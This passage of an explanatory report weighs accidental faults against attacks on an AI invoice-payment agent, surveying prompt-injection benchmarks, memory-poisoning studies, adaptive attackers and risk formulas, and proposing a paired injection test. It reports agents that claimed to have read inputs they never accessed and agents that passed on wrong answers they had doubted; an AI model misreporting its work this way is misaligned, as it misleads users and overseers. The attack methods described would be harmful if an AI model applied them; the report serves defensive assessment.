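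The invoice company can get much of the same coverage by having the security tester follow one invoice from the mail server to the bank and list every program that opens, converts or stores it. The tester can then apply STRIDE to any programs missing from the control diagram, starting with those that share a server or a password with the vendor record.

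## Measuring how AI systems respond to faulty inputs and prompt injection

The scores in the invoice company's worksheets are guesses until somebody runs the agent and counts its mistakes. Published tests of other agents can help the company decide which mistakes to look for. But researchers have mostly tested accidental faults on some agents and attacks on others, with different tasks and definitions of failure, so their results are hard to combine.

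### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding a fact on the web or in an attached file, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, reformatted data and tool failures, but did not test attacks.

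Their measure of consistency starts with p, the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task. The score for that task is:

Consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets a consistency score of 0.36, while an agent that gets the same result in all five scores 1, whether it succeeds or fails. An invoice agent that misread the same smudged 3 as an 8 every time would therefore score 1.

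Consistency was low for every model, although the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy improved much more. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. The order would matter for the invoice agent, which has to search the supplier's e-mails before it pays.

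To test how rewording affects models, the researchers had a language model rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. Some models performed much worse than others on these versions. Honest suppliers will announce a new bank in hundreds of ways, so the company should include such variation in its tests.

The airline tasks are closest to the company's situation because the agents could issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A language model identified the violations, so any mistakes it made affect the counts.

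*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a single run can mislead. Across 50 repeated tasks, the outcome varied for 18% of tasks with the model GPT-Sol and 46% with Sonnet. The average score barely changed because some tasks went better the second time and others went worse. In a larger set of 87 tasks with five runs each, 24 tasks succeeded at least once but only 12 succeeded every time. A single run would have shown about 17 successes, without showing which of those tasks would succeed consistently.

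### When a tool fails

Rabanser and colleagues also simulated timeouts, server errors or similar faults in a fifth of the agents' tool calls. Most models did nearly as well as they had without faults.

However, the test may have been easy. In the published pseudocode, the software itself retries each affected call up to three times before returning an error, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed that code, the agents encountered errors in only about 2% of their calls.

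*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) used harsher faults. Agents had to read some files, create an entry in GitLab (a system for managing software projects), write a report and verify the result. The instructions supplied the exact text to enter, so the task tested agents' ability to carry out steps, not to write. The main experiment planned 1,944 runs with three older OpenAI models. When the server rejected the first three attempts to change anything, almost no runs succeeded.

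Temporary rate limits, where a server refuses requests for a few seconds because it has received too many, caused fewer failures when ordinary software retried the command. In an earlier experiment by Gupta, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 48 rate-limited runs without an automatic retry and 46 of 48 with one.

Advice to the agent was less dependable than a retry. Gupta compared two messages that an agent might receive when it tried to finish too early. One listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step was still blocked. The other, a neutral message, only invited it to take another turn. GPT-4o mini completed 124 of 216 runs with the advice and 142 with the neutral message. In 20 cases only the agent with the neutral message succeeded, and in all 20 the advised agent gave up because of a rate limit of one or five seconds. In a separate experiment with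 a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the advised agent did worse in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none.

Giving up is usually the less harmful mistake for an agent that pays invoices, since a clerk can send a late payment the next day. A lost confirmation is more dangerous, because the agent may retry an order that the bank has already carried out and pay twice. Gupta's later experiments include lost replies, but the test software guards against duplicate commands, so the results don't show how often an unprotected agent would repeat one.

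Some agents don't tell the user when a tool is missing. In a case study from *AgentAbstain* (2026), researchers removed the tool for reading an application on a university's financial-aid portal. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. In another case, a required verification tool was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 told the user and offered three options, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. These are individual examples and don't establish a failure rate. The invoice company could run a similar test by switching off the e-mail search and checking whether the agent claims to have found no notice.

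### When a tool returns a wrong answer

Unlike a timeout, a stale vendor record produces no error message and looks just like a current one. In the closest published test, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. They altered the results these tools returned and counted how often the models put the wrong information in their final answers.

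The web search test used 418 factual questions. One version replaced the right answer with one that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with it, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The models repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time on average, ranging from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4 nano. They repeated less plausible answers less often, averaging 37% for invented names and implausible numbers and 13% for answers unrelated to the question.

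More capable models did somewhat better. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the outdated or confusable answer roughly half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a search, the altered results misled them in 33% to 40% of cases.

The invoice agent cannot rely on such knowledge, because no model learns a small supplier's bank details in training. It has to detect that two documents conflict. The experiment suggests that detecting a conflict may not be enough. Some agents questioned the altered result in their written reasoning, and even stated the right answer there, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and did little harm when the tools returned correct results.

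These percentages show how often an agent passes on an error that has already reached it, since the researchers supplied a wrong answer every time. To estimate the rate of accidental failure in ordinary use, the company would also need to know how often its vendor record is out of date.

### Prompt injection and the conditions behind each rate

Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker's method. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an early benchmark by Zhan and colleagues with 1,054 test cases. Attacks using injected text succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 in about a quarter of cases, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction. AgentDojo followed in 2024 and became a common test for both attacks and defences. Attack success rates on such benchmarks are reportedly very low against several recent defences.

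Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGUS* that those tests are too easy. In a typical older task, the user tells the agent exactly how much to pay and to which account, so a defence can block anything the user did not mention. But someone who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill expects it to take the amount and the account from the bill, so the defence cannot ignore what the bill contains. The invoice agent likewise has to use the contents of every invoice it reads.

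Weng and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentLure, from 40 tasks of this sort. They paired each task with eight kinds of attack, for a total of 320 samples, and wrote the malicious text to fit the surrounding document. The attacks succeeded in 28.8% of samples without an added defence. ARGUS, the defence they propose, traces each action back to the text that led to it and blocks actions that depend on suspicious passages. With ARGUS, the attacks succeeded in 3.8% of samples, and the agent completed 87.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. The same team designed the benchmark and the defence, so an independent trial would be useful.

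In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested a slower attack on assistants that remember things between conversations. The attacker plants text in a document so that the assistant stores a false memory about its user, which may influence what it does weeks later. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's later actions. If the invoice agent kept memories between conversations, a single document might plant a false memory that the finance department always approves changes from a certain supplier.

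*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" differently, to mean the share of episodes that a language model judged unsafe. It reports an average of 47.1% for 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios. In one scenario, a summary states that a building has passed all its inspections, but the source records show that a fire inspection is still pending. The attacker plays an impatient user who urges the agent to rely on the summary. The agent approves the building even though it has already read the records. This is closer to giving in to social pressure than to following an instruction that someone has hidden in a document.

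| Test | Success rate | Attempts | What the attacker knows or controls | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLure, by Weng and colleagues | 28.8% | One per sample | Knows the task and writes text to fit it | None added |
| AgentLure with ARGUS | 3.8% | One per sample | Same | ARGUS |
| False memories in GPT-5.5, by Pulipaka and colleagues | Up to 99.8% stored | One document, after automated rehearsal | Controls a document but can't see the assistant's memory or hidden instructions | None added |
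| False memories in Claude Sonnet 4.6, for agent actions | 7.5% stored | Same | Same | None added |
| Unsafe episodes, by Jia and colleagues | 47.1% | Up to four messages | Plays the user and reacts to each reply | A written warning in half of the episodes |

The rates in the table can't be ranked against one another. For example, a stored memory does no harm until the assistant retrieves and acts on it. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested the attack from start to finish in one setup, it produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 41% to 74% of ordinary conversations and in up to 66% of the related agent tasks.

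### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use text written or selected in advance. An attacker can change the text after each failure, but research on defences has been slow to reflect this. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 14 used automated methods to search for text that makes an attack succeed. They found that defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on fixed templates, so a defence could look strong because nobody had tried to find its weak points.

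Wang and colleagues also tested eight defences on tasks where the agent had to act on what it read. No defence combined strong protection with good performance and speed. Some had looked effective on older benchmarks because they suppressed the outside text. An invoice agent with such a defence would be safe mainly because it could not use the invoices.

Attackers can improve their text without knowing how a model works internally. Pulipaka and colleagues repeatedly had one language model propose wordings and another explain why they had failed. The final wording worked in documents it had not been written for. Some defences reduced the number of false memories, but they were unreliable across models and against attacks adapted to them. Weng and colleagues report that ARGUS withstood an attacker who had full knowledge of how it works. That is a much stronger claim than a low attack success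 rate on fixed samples, but its strength still depends on how skilled and persistent the attacker was.

A tester should therefore report a curve instead of a single rate, showing the share of cases in which an attack has succeeded after one attempt, ten attempts and so on. The tester should also say whether the attacker could see which attempts had failed and why.

### Whether resistance to faults predicts resistance to attacks

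Few researchers have tested the same system against both faults and attacks, and the results so far give little support to the assumption that an agent that handles faults well will also resist attacks. A company would save money if it could rely on that assumption.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) combined accidental faults and deliberate attacks in a single simulation. The simulation corrupted stored data, sent misleading messages, interfered with the results of tools and caused outages. Outages accounted for 46% of the lost task success, interference with tools for 38%, and corrupted data and misleading messages together for the remaining 16%. The experiment had only five tasks. It also measured whether the agent completed its task, which can miss an attack altogether, such as when an agent pays the real supplier and then sends a second payment to a thief.

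Two separate studies allow a rough comparison between faulty inputs and prompt injection. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally likely to repeat an outdated search result. But when Pulipaka and colleagues planted text written to be obeyed, GPT-5.4 stored more than 97% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 7.5% of those aimed at agent actions. The studies used different Claude versions and different tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that developers can train a model to distrust instructions in a document without making it better at doubting a plain factual claim.

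### Random and chosen bit flips

Research on computer memory provides a cleaner comparison of accidents and attacks, because both can cause the same physical fault. A neural network stores its learned values as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can sometimes flip one deliberately by exploiting a weakness in the memory chip.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and deliberate bit flips in an image classifier whose weights were stored in about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among the 1,000 possible categories. The attacker needed to know the network's weights to calculate which flips would be most damaging.

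An engineer who tested the classifier with random bit flips would have correctly concluded that it tolerates accidental memory errors very well, but the test would almost certainly have missed the 13 bits that destroy it. Honest suppliers' misprints are also a poor sample of what a thief might write in an invoice to attack a company's language model. The thief can't see inside the model and so has less information to work with, but can choose every word of the invoice.

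### A paired test for the invoice agent

The company could settle the question for its own agent by sending it the same wrong bank details in several ways. For each test invoice, it picks the supplier's correct account, A, and a wrong account, W, which differs from A by one digit. It then prepares five versions:

| Version | Vendor record | Invoice | Supplier's e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A | A | No notice |
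| Stale record | W | A | No notice |
| Misprint | An old account | W | Genuine notice that the new details are on the invoice |
| Plain forgery | A | W | No notice |
| Forgery with an instruction | A | W, with text written to be obeyed | No notice |

The agent should follow the revised rule from the failure analysis: hold the payment and ask a clerk whenever the invoice and the record disagree. It should pay the clean invoice and hold the other four. Under the original rule, the agent would be complying with its instructions when it paid W in the stale-record and misprint versions, so the test would only confirm that the rule was bad.

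The plain forgery is a control. The last version differs from it only in the added instruction, so any increase in wrong payments comes from that instruction. Without the control, the company could not tell whether the agent had obeyed the instruction or simply trusted the account number on the invoice.

Using the same account number, W, throughout keeps the comparison fair, but it makes the stale record a little unrealistic, since a supplier's old and new account numbers rarely differ by only one digit. The agent might dismiss such a small difference as a typing error. The company should repeat part of the test with an unrelated account number to see whether the results change.

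Suppose the company prepares 200 invoices in all five versions and runs each version five times, which makes 5,000 runs. It uses a copy of the payment system that can't send real money, and starts each run with a fresh context. Ordinary software can grade the results without a language model by comparing the account on each payment order with A and W. The software should record the agent's order separately from what the payment system did with it. If the payment system blocks unknown accounts, it will stop payments to W in three of the four faulty versions, so completed payments alone won't show how often the agent was fooled. It would allow payments to W in the stale-record version, where W is the recorded account.

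The pairing also lets the company check whether the agent fails on the same invoices in both cases. Suppose the agent pays W at least once for 20 of the 200 misprints and 30 of the 200 forgeries with an instruction. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, about 20 × 30 / 200 = 3 invoices would appear in both groups. An overlap of 12 would suggest a common cause, such as a layout that the agent reads badly, and fixing that problem might reduce both kinds of failure. An overlap of three or four would mean the company can't use its results on misprints to predict which forgeries will work.

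*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. For example, the company could limit how many clean invoices the agent may hold. Without that limit, an agent that held every invoice would be useless but still get a perfect score on the other four versions.

All the attack texts in this part of the test are fixed, so the security tester should carry out a second part using attacks of their own. The tester could make 50 attempts on each of 20 of the invoices, knowing the payment rules and seeing whether each payment went through. The company should keep these results separate from those for the fixed texts, because the tester will have concentrated on whatever worked.

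### What a clean result shows

Suppose the company also runs the agent on 3,000 ordinary invoices from honest suppliers and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, the company sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

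The company can then say with 95% confidence that the rate of accidental failure is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. At 50,000 invoices a year, a rate just under the limit would still mean nearly 50 wrong payments. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. For the invoice agent, the definition has to cover payments that went to the wrong account without anyone noticing, so somebody must know the correct account for every test invoice. The sample also needs the usual proportion of bad scans and recent changes of bank. If the company left those out, the 0.1% would apply only to easy invoices.

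Each of the 3,000 trials should use a different invoice. Running 300 invoices ten times each gives the same number of runs but much less information, because an agent that handles an invoice correctly once will probably do so again. In the 87 repeated tasks reported in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, about 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task. If the same split held for invoices, the 3,000 repeated runs would be worth about 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.78) ≈ 370 independent trials, and the limit would be about 0.8% instead of 0.1%.

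Even a perfect sample of honest invoices gives no upper bound on how often an attack will succeed. If one honest invoice in a million triggers a flaw, the flaw has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials, but a thief could still trigger it at will.

Replacing the honest invoices with 3,000 attack texts would not solve this problem. If none of them worked, the company would have an upper limit on the success rate of texts drawn from the same collection, but a thief could write one that isn't in it. The tester's adaptive attempts have a similar limitation, although a single success would prove that a weakness exists. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the company should report that number, what the tester knew and which safeguards were running, but should not convert the result into a probability that the next thief will fail.

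## Estimating accident and attack risk on one scale

The invoice company can't find out by testing how often thieves will succeed, but it still has to decide whether to focus more on theft or on accidents. FMVEA's attack scores don't help, because a score of 11 isn't a count of thefts. The company needs to express both risks in the same unit, such as wrong payments or dollars lost per year.

### A year of wrong payments

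The inputs in this calculation are invented. Suppose the company has grown and now receives 100,000 honest invoices a year. For one in 10,000 of them, the agent orders a payment to the wrong account through a mistake that the checker (the second language model) is able to catch, such as mixing up two suppliers. The checker misses 2% of these mistakes, so the expected number of accidental wrong payments is:

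100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year

Mistakes that the checker cannot catch, such as a misread digit, would need a separate line.

The company also receives 20 malicious invoices a year, and the agent obeys the hidden instructions in 5% of them. If the checker, which reads the same text, approves half of the resulting orders, the expected number of thefts is:

20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year

The company should therefore expect an accidental wrong payment about once every five years and a theft about once every two years, even though honest invoices outnumber malicious ones by 5,000 to one.

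An assessor who had tested the checker only on honest mistakes might use its 2% miss rate for attacks too. That would give 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 thefts a year, or one every 50 years, which is 25 times too low.

The amounts also differ between accidents and thefts. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. For accidents, that average is the size of an average invoice, say $1,000, and for thefts it is probably the $10,000 limit.

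Accidents: 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 a year

Attacks: 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 a year

An assessor who used both the accidental miss rate and the average invoice would have put the attack losses at $20 a year.

The $5,000 annual theft loss is an average that no single year will match exactly. If the 20 attempts succeed or fail independently, the company loses nothing in about 60% of years, $10,000 in about 31% and at least $20,000 in the remaining 9%. Pan and colleagues warn that the harm from AI agents is often more lopsided than this, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The company should therefore report the spread of possible losses along with the average.

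Each malicious invoice has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of success. That sounds low, but a thief can keep trying. If one thief sends 100 invoices and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The real figure would be lower for a thief who never changes the wording and higher for one who learns from each failure. A thief who finds a wording that works can also reuse it until the company notices.

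### Checkers that fail together

The gap between a 2% and a 50% miss rate is an assumption here, but some evidence supports the effect behind it. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure, where several safeguards fail from one shared cause. Pan and colleagues conclude that nobody should multiply the reliabilities of such agents without evidence that they fail independently.

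If the agent and the checker each obey 5% of malicious invoices, the expected number of thefts ranges from zero to one a year, depending on how often both obey the same invoice. The 0.5 thefts in the calculation correspond to the checker obeying half of the malicious invoices that the agent obeys.

The shared cause can also be the information both models receive. According to work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, cited by Pan and colleagues, a stage in a chain of agents that adds no new information only reprocesses the evidence passed to it and may lose some. The checker cannot notice a misread digit for this reason, and buying the checker from another developer would not fix the problem.

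The company can't estimate the checker's accidental miss rate from ordinary records in a reasonable time either. With ten mistaken orders a year and a 2% miss rate, it would see one miss every five years on average. To get a useful estimate, it would have to plant several hundred mix-ups in a test copy of the system.

An attack can also raise the accident rate. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) models a self-driving car that meets hazards at random and may overlook them. A successful attack makes the car's perception system or safety monitor less reliable until the system recovers, so the car is more likely to crash when it meets a hazard that the attacker did not create. The same could happen to the invoice company. If a thief took the checker down for a week and the software kept sending payments, the agent's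 ordinary mix-ups would go through. At ten mix-ups a year, the company would expect about 0.19 wrong payments in that week, nearly as many as it would otherwise expect in a whole year.

### Joining attacks and failures in Cyber LOPA

Chemical engineers use a calculation of the same form, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate the rate of an event that could start an accident, such as a valve jamming, and multiply it by the probability that all the safeguards fail. They normally assume that the safeguards fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends the method to attacks, for which that assumption does not hold.

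A chemical plant has a control system that runs the process and a safety system that shuts it down in an emergency. Engineers give the two systems separate sensors, valves and power supplies, so their physical failures are close to independent. But the systems often exchange data over a communication link, and an attacker who has taken over one may be able to use the link to reach the other. Let c be the probability that a direct attack on the control system succeeds, and s the same for the safety system. Let m be the probability that an attacker can move from the control system to the safety system, and n the probability of moving the other way. The probability that attackers defeat both systems is:

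P(both) = c(s + m) + sn − cs(m + n)

With no link, m and n are zero and the formula reduces to c × s. Tantawy and colleagues worked through an example on a Qatar University test system that connects industrial control equipment to a simulated reactor. Their values were c = 0.033, s = 0.003, m = 0.0426 and n = 0.2813. These give a probability of about 0.0023 that both systems fall, more than 20 times the 0.0001 given by c × s.

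They then calculated how physically reliable the safety system would have to be to keep reactor overflows below one per million years. If they ignored attacks, the system could fail no more than once in 113 emergencies. If they included the attack probabilities above, it could fail no more than once in 500.

Reliability and security can substitute for each other only up to a point. Tantawy and colleagues considered a design that secured the link better, lowering m to 0.03, but left the safety system slightly more open to direct attack, raising s to 0.004. They calculated that the safety system could fail no more than once in 643 emergencies to meet the target, so one that failed once in 600 was not good enough. If s rose above about 0.007, no amount of physical reliability would meet the target.

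The formula is sound, but its inputs are weak. Tantawy and colleagues based their attack probabilities on their own attempts to break into the equipment and on a public database of vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that researchers dispute such figures. An error of 0.001 in s changes the required reliability by about 15% when the attack probabilities are small and by about 80% near the limit. Tantawy and colleagues also assume that operators will fail to stop an overflow by hand 10% of the time, whether a fault or an attack caused it. An attacker who controlled the readings might keep the operators from noticing the overflow, so this assumption may repeat the mistake of using an accidental miss rate for attacks.

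They assume one successful attack on the control system in 100 years. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack, and suggest testing how much the results depend on that number.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The invoice company's estimate of 20 malicious invoices a year is just as doubtful, because it reflects last year's payment limit and safeguards, and changing either may change the number. The number of honest misprints doesn't depend on the payment limit, but the number of malicious invoices probably does. With a 2.5% chance of getting $10,000, a thief can expect to make $250 from each invoice, before costs. If the company raised the limit to $20,000, a thief could expect $500, and more thieves would find it worth the trouble. If a better checker lowered their chances, some would try other companies instead.

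The estimate of attack losses multiplies a threat (20 malicious invoices), a vulnerability (2.5%) and a consequence ($10,000). The US Department of Homeland Security has used a framework based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that such methods can fail to direct money where it would reduce risk most. One objection is that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, and this omission can reverse a ranking of risks.

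Suppose the company has two offices, each of which receives ten malicious $10,000 invoices a year. In the northern office, 20% of these invoices lead to a payment at any time of year. In the southern office, none do while the checker is running, but 50% do during outages, which take up a fifth of the year, so the office's average vulnerability is 10%.

| Office | Threat × vulnerability × consequence | Expected loss if thieves wait for outages |
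|---|---|---|
| Northern | 10 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Southern | 10 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $10,000 | 10 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50,000 |

According to the formula, the company should protect the northern office first. But if thieves can tell when the southern checker is down, the southern office will lose more than twice as much. The averages are correct in both cases, so measuring them more precisely would not help.

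Treating outages as a separate scenario, with its own threat and vulnerability, would make the formula give the right answer here, but only because the analyst already knew what thieves could observe and how they would use it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's alternative, which is to build that reasoning into the model. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those predictions to choose a defence.

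### Modelling the thief's decision

The company would have to know what a thief wants and believes to predict the thief's best response. Adversarial risk analysis accounts for uncertainty about both. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options and knows that the other side knows its own. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The defender assigns probabilities to what attackers might want, believe and be able to do, then simulates their decisions many times. The attack probability is the share of simulations in which the attackers choose to attack.

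A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose 40 thieves each consider sending the company one malicious invoice a year. The company doesn't know what an attempt costs a thief in time and risk, but considers every figure from $0 to $500 equally likely. A thief goes ahead if the expected gain is greater than the cost. At present the expected gain is $250, so half of the thieves go ahead and the company receives 20 malicious invoices a year.

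| Design | Malicious invoices a year | Expected loss if thieves respond | Expected loss if the number stays at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present design | 20 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Limit raised to $20,000 | 40 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Checker misses 10% of attacks instead of 50% | 4 | $200 | $1,000 |

Doubling the limit quadruples the expected loss, because each theft is twice as large and twice as many thieves try. A better checker reduces the loss more than it would if the attack rate were fixed, because it also deters thieves. But if thieves don't know about the better checker, they will keep sending 20 invoices and the expected loss will be $1,000.

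The range of $0 to $500 is a guess. If an attempt never cost more than $50, all 40 thieves would go ahead under any of the three designs. Adversarial risk analysis replaces a guess about the number of attacks with guesses about the attackers' motives, which may be no more accurate. The method's advantage is that the estimate changes when the company changes its defences, and a reader can see why.

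*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to systems that contain AI. Rios Insua, a co-author, had earlier developed a version for cybersecurity in general. The framework divides a system into blocks and estimates the probability that each block will fail to withstand an attack. For a block that contains a trained model, this probability comes from a security evaluation curve, which plots the model's accuracy against the strength of an attack.

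In their example, a classifier of handwritten digits is about 93% accurate under an attack of a certain strength if it has any of three defences, and about 87% accurate without one. The estimated failure probabilities are therefore 0.07 and 0.13. They include any digits that the classifier would have misread without an attack, and they apply to one standard way of altering images. A thief who could try other ways might succeed more often.

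Camacho and colleagues illustrate the whole method with a company that rents out self-driving cars. A terrorist group and a criminal gang can attack this company or two competitors, and they know which safeguards the company has installed. In the simulation, each attacker picks the option with the highest expected value to itself. With compulsory insurance and no new safeguards, the company had a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year. The best combination within a budget of €3,400 lowered that loss threshold to €59,520. It consisted of the same insurance, a defence for the machine-learning models, and software to find and patch vulnerabilities and detect intruders.

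That improvement depends on the example's assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and the company would still have to add ordinary accidents such as a failed sensor. The same combination remained the best when Camacho and colleagues varied how much the company disliked risk, but this doesn't show that it would remain the best under different assumptions about the attackers' motives. They acknowledge that the method requires intensive modelling but consider it worthwhile when the stakes are high. The invoice company could probably learn most of what it needs from the small table.

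### FRIESA-K

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a single score for the risk that remains after an AI agent's controls have done their work. The analyst describes one path to failure, such as a corrupted record that misleads the agent and leads to a harmful action, and calculates:

Risk = F × R × E × S × A / K

F is how often the threat arises, R is how reachable the path is, and E is how easily someone can exploit it. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the harm spreads. K measures the effect of the controls and is the probability of a catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them. Both probabilities come from a Markov model, in which the system moves at given rates between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic.

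K is the most useful part because it scores a control by how much difference the control makes. In the invoice calculation, the checker's K would be 1 / 0.02 = 50 against accidents and 1 / 0.5 = 2 against attacks. An analyst who used 50 for both would again underestimate thefts by a factor of 25.

The final scores are harder to use. An agent that processes loan documents scores 966,412 and a warehouse robot scores 2,563,283. Karim and colleagues state that the scores are "not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units" and are only for comparison. But the comparison largely reflects the values they chose for S and A. Those values alone would make the robot's score 2.64 times the loan agent's, and the actual ratio is 2.65.

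They also ran 5,000 simulations of each case to obtain a range of scores, which shows the effect of the uncertainty they assumed but does not check the scores against real losses. The formula treats the factors in the numerator as independent, so Cox's objection about correlations applies to it. Karim and colleagues list both calibration and correlation as future work. Until that work is done, the invoice company could use K to compare controls on one path, but it should not compare a FRIESA-K score with a loss in dollars.

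Armato and colleagues create a common scale differently, by placing hardware failure probabilities and attack feasibility ratings in the same risk matrix. Unlike a failure probability, a feasibility rating describes how easy an attack is rather than how often it happens, so an attack can be rated highly feasible yet cause no loss because nobody attempts it.

### What to report when the attack rate is unknown

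The company would do better to report its two estimates separately than to add them. Both are in dollars a year, so they can be added to give an expected loss of $5,200 a year. But readers who saw only that total wouldn't know that nearly all of it comes from the less reliable estimate.

The accident estimate needs a range too. If the company knew only that it had gone a year without an accidental wrong payment, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, with 95% confidence. At $1,000 each, those payments would cost $3,000 a year instead of $200. Tests with planted mistakes would narrow the range.

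For attacks, the company should start with conditional results, which describe what happens if somebody attacks. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) follows this order, assessing consequences and vulnerabilities before the likelihood of a threat. The invoice company could report that the agent obeyed 5% of malicious invoices in its test, that the checker approved half of the resulting orders, and that each theft would cost up to $10,000. It should give the test conditions with these figures.

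It can then show the expected yearly loss for a range of attack rates and success rates:

| Malicious invoices a year | 0.5% succeed | 2.5% succeed | 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 200 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The 5% column assumes that the checker approves every order the agent makes after obeying a hidden instruction. If the agent's own rate is right, this column gives the highest possible loss for a given number of invoices. The nine losses range from $100 to $100,000, but this wide range is still useful because only one loss is below the accident estimate of $200.

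A break-even value makes the same comparison without naming an attack rate. Each malicious invoice has an expected cost of 0.025 × $10,000 = $250, so attacks cost as much as accidents when the company receives:

$200 / $250 = 0.8 malicious invoices a year

The break-even value rises from 0.4 to 4 malicious invoices as the success rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. At a 2.5% success rate, the break-even value would be 12 if accidents cost $3,000 a year instead of $200. The company doesn't know whether it will receive 20 malicious invoices or 60, but it may be confident that it will receive more than four. In that case, it has good reason to treat theft as the larger risk unless its accident losses turn out to be near the top of their range.

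Some analysts leave out the attack rate and plan for the worst case. *Game Theory in Defence Applications*, a review, describes how Kanturska and colleagues did this for journeys through a transport network where the probability of attack on each road was unknown. Their method spreads the risk over several routes. The review also reports Bier's view that putting all resources into preventing the single worst outcome is generally not ideal, and that defenders should hedge. For the invoice company, the worst case may be a thief who finds a wording that works every time. The company should report the size of that loss but not base its whole budget on it.

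The company can also calculate a break-even number of malicious invoices from the loss it is willing to accept. If the directors would tolerate average theft losses of $10,000 a year, the limit at the 2.5% success rate is 40 malicious invoices a year. They then only have to judge whether the true number is likely to be above or below 40. The number that staff and filters have caught gives them a minimum, because it leaves out any that went undetected.

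## Choosing safeguards and revising the assessment after incidents

With its two loss estimates in hand, the invoice company has to decide what to spend its budget on. Some safeguards reduce losses from accidents and thefts alike, while others work mainly against one of them:

| Safeguard | Against accidents | Against attacks | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
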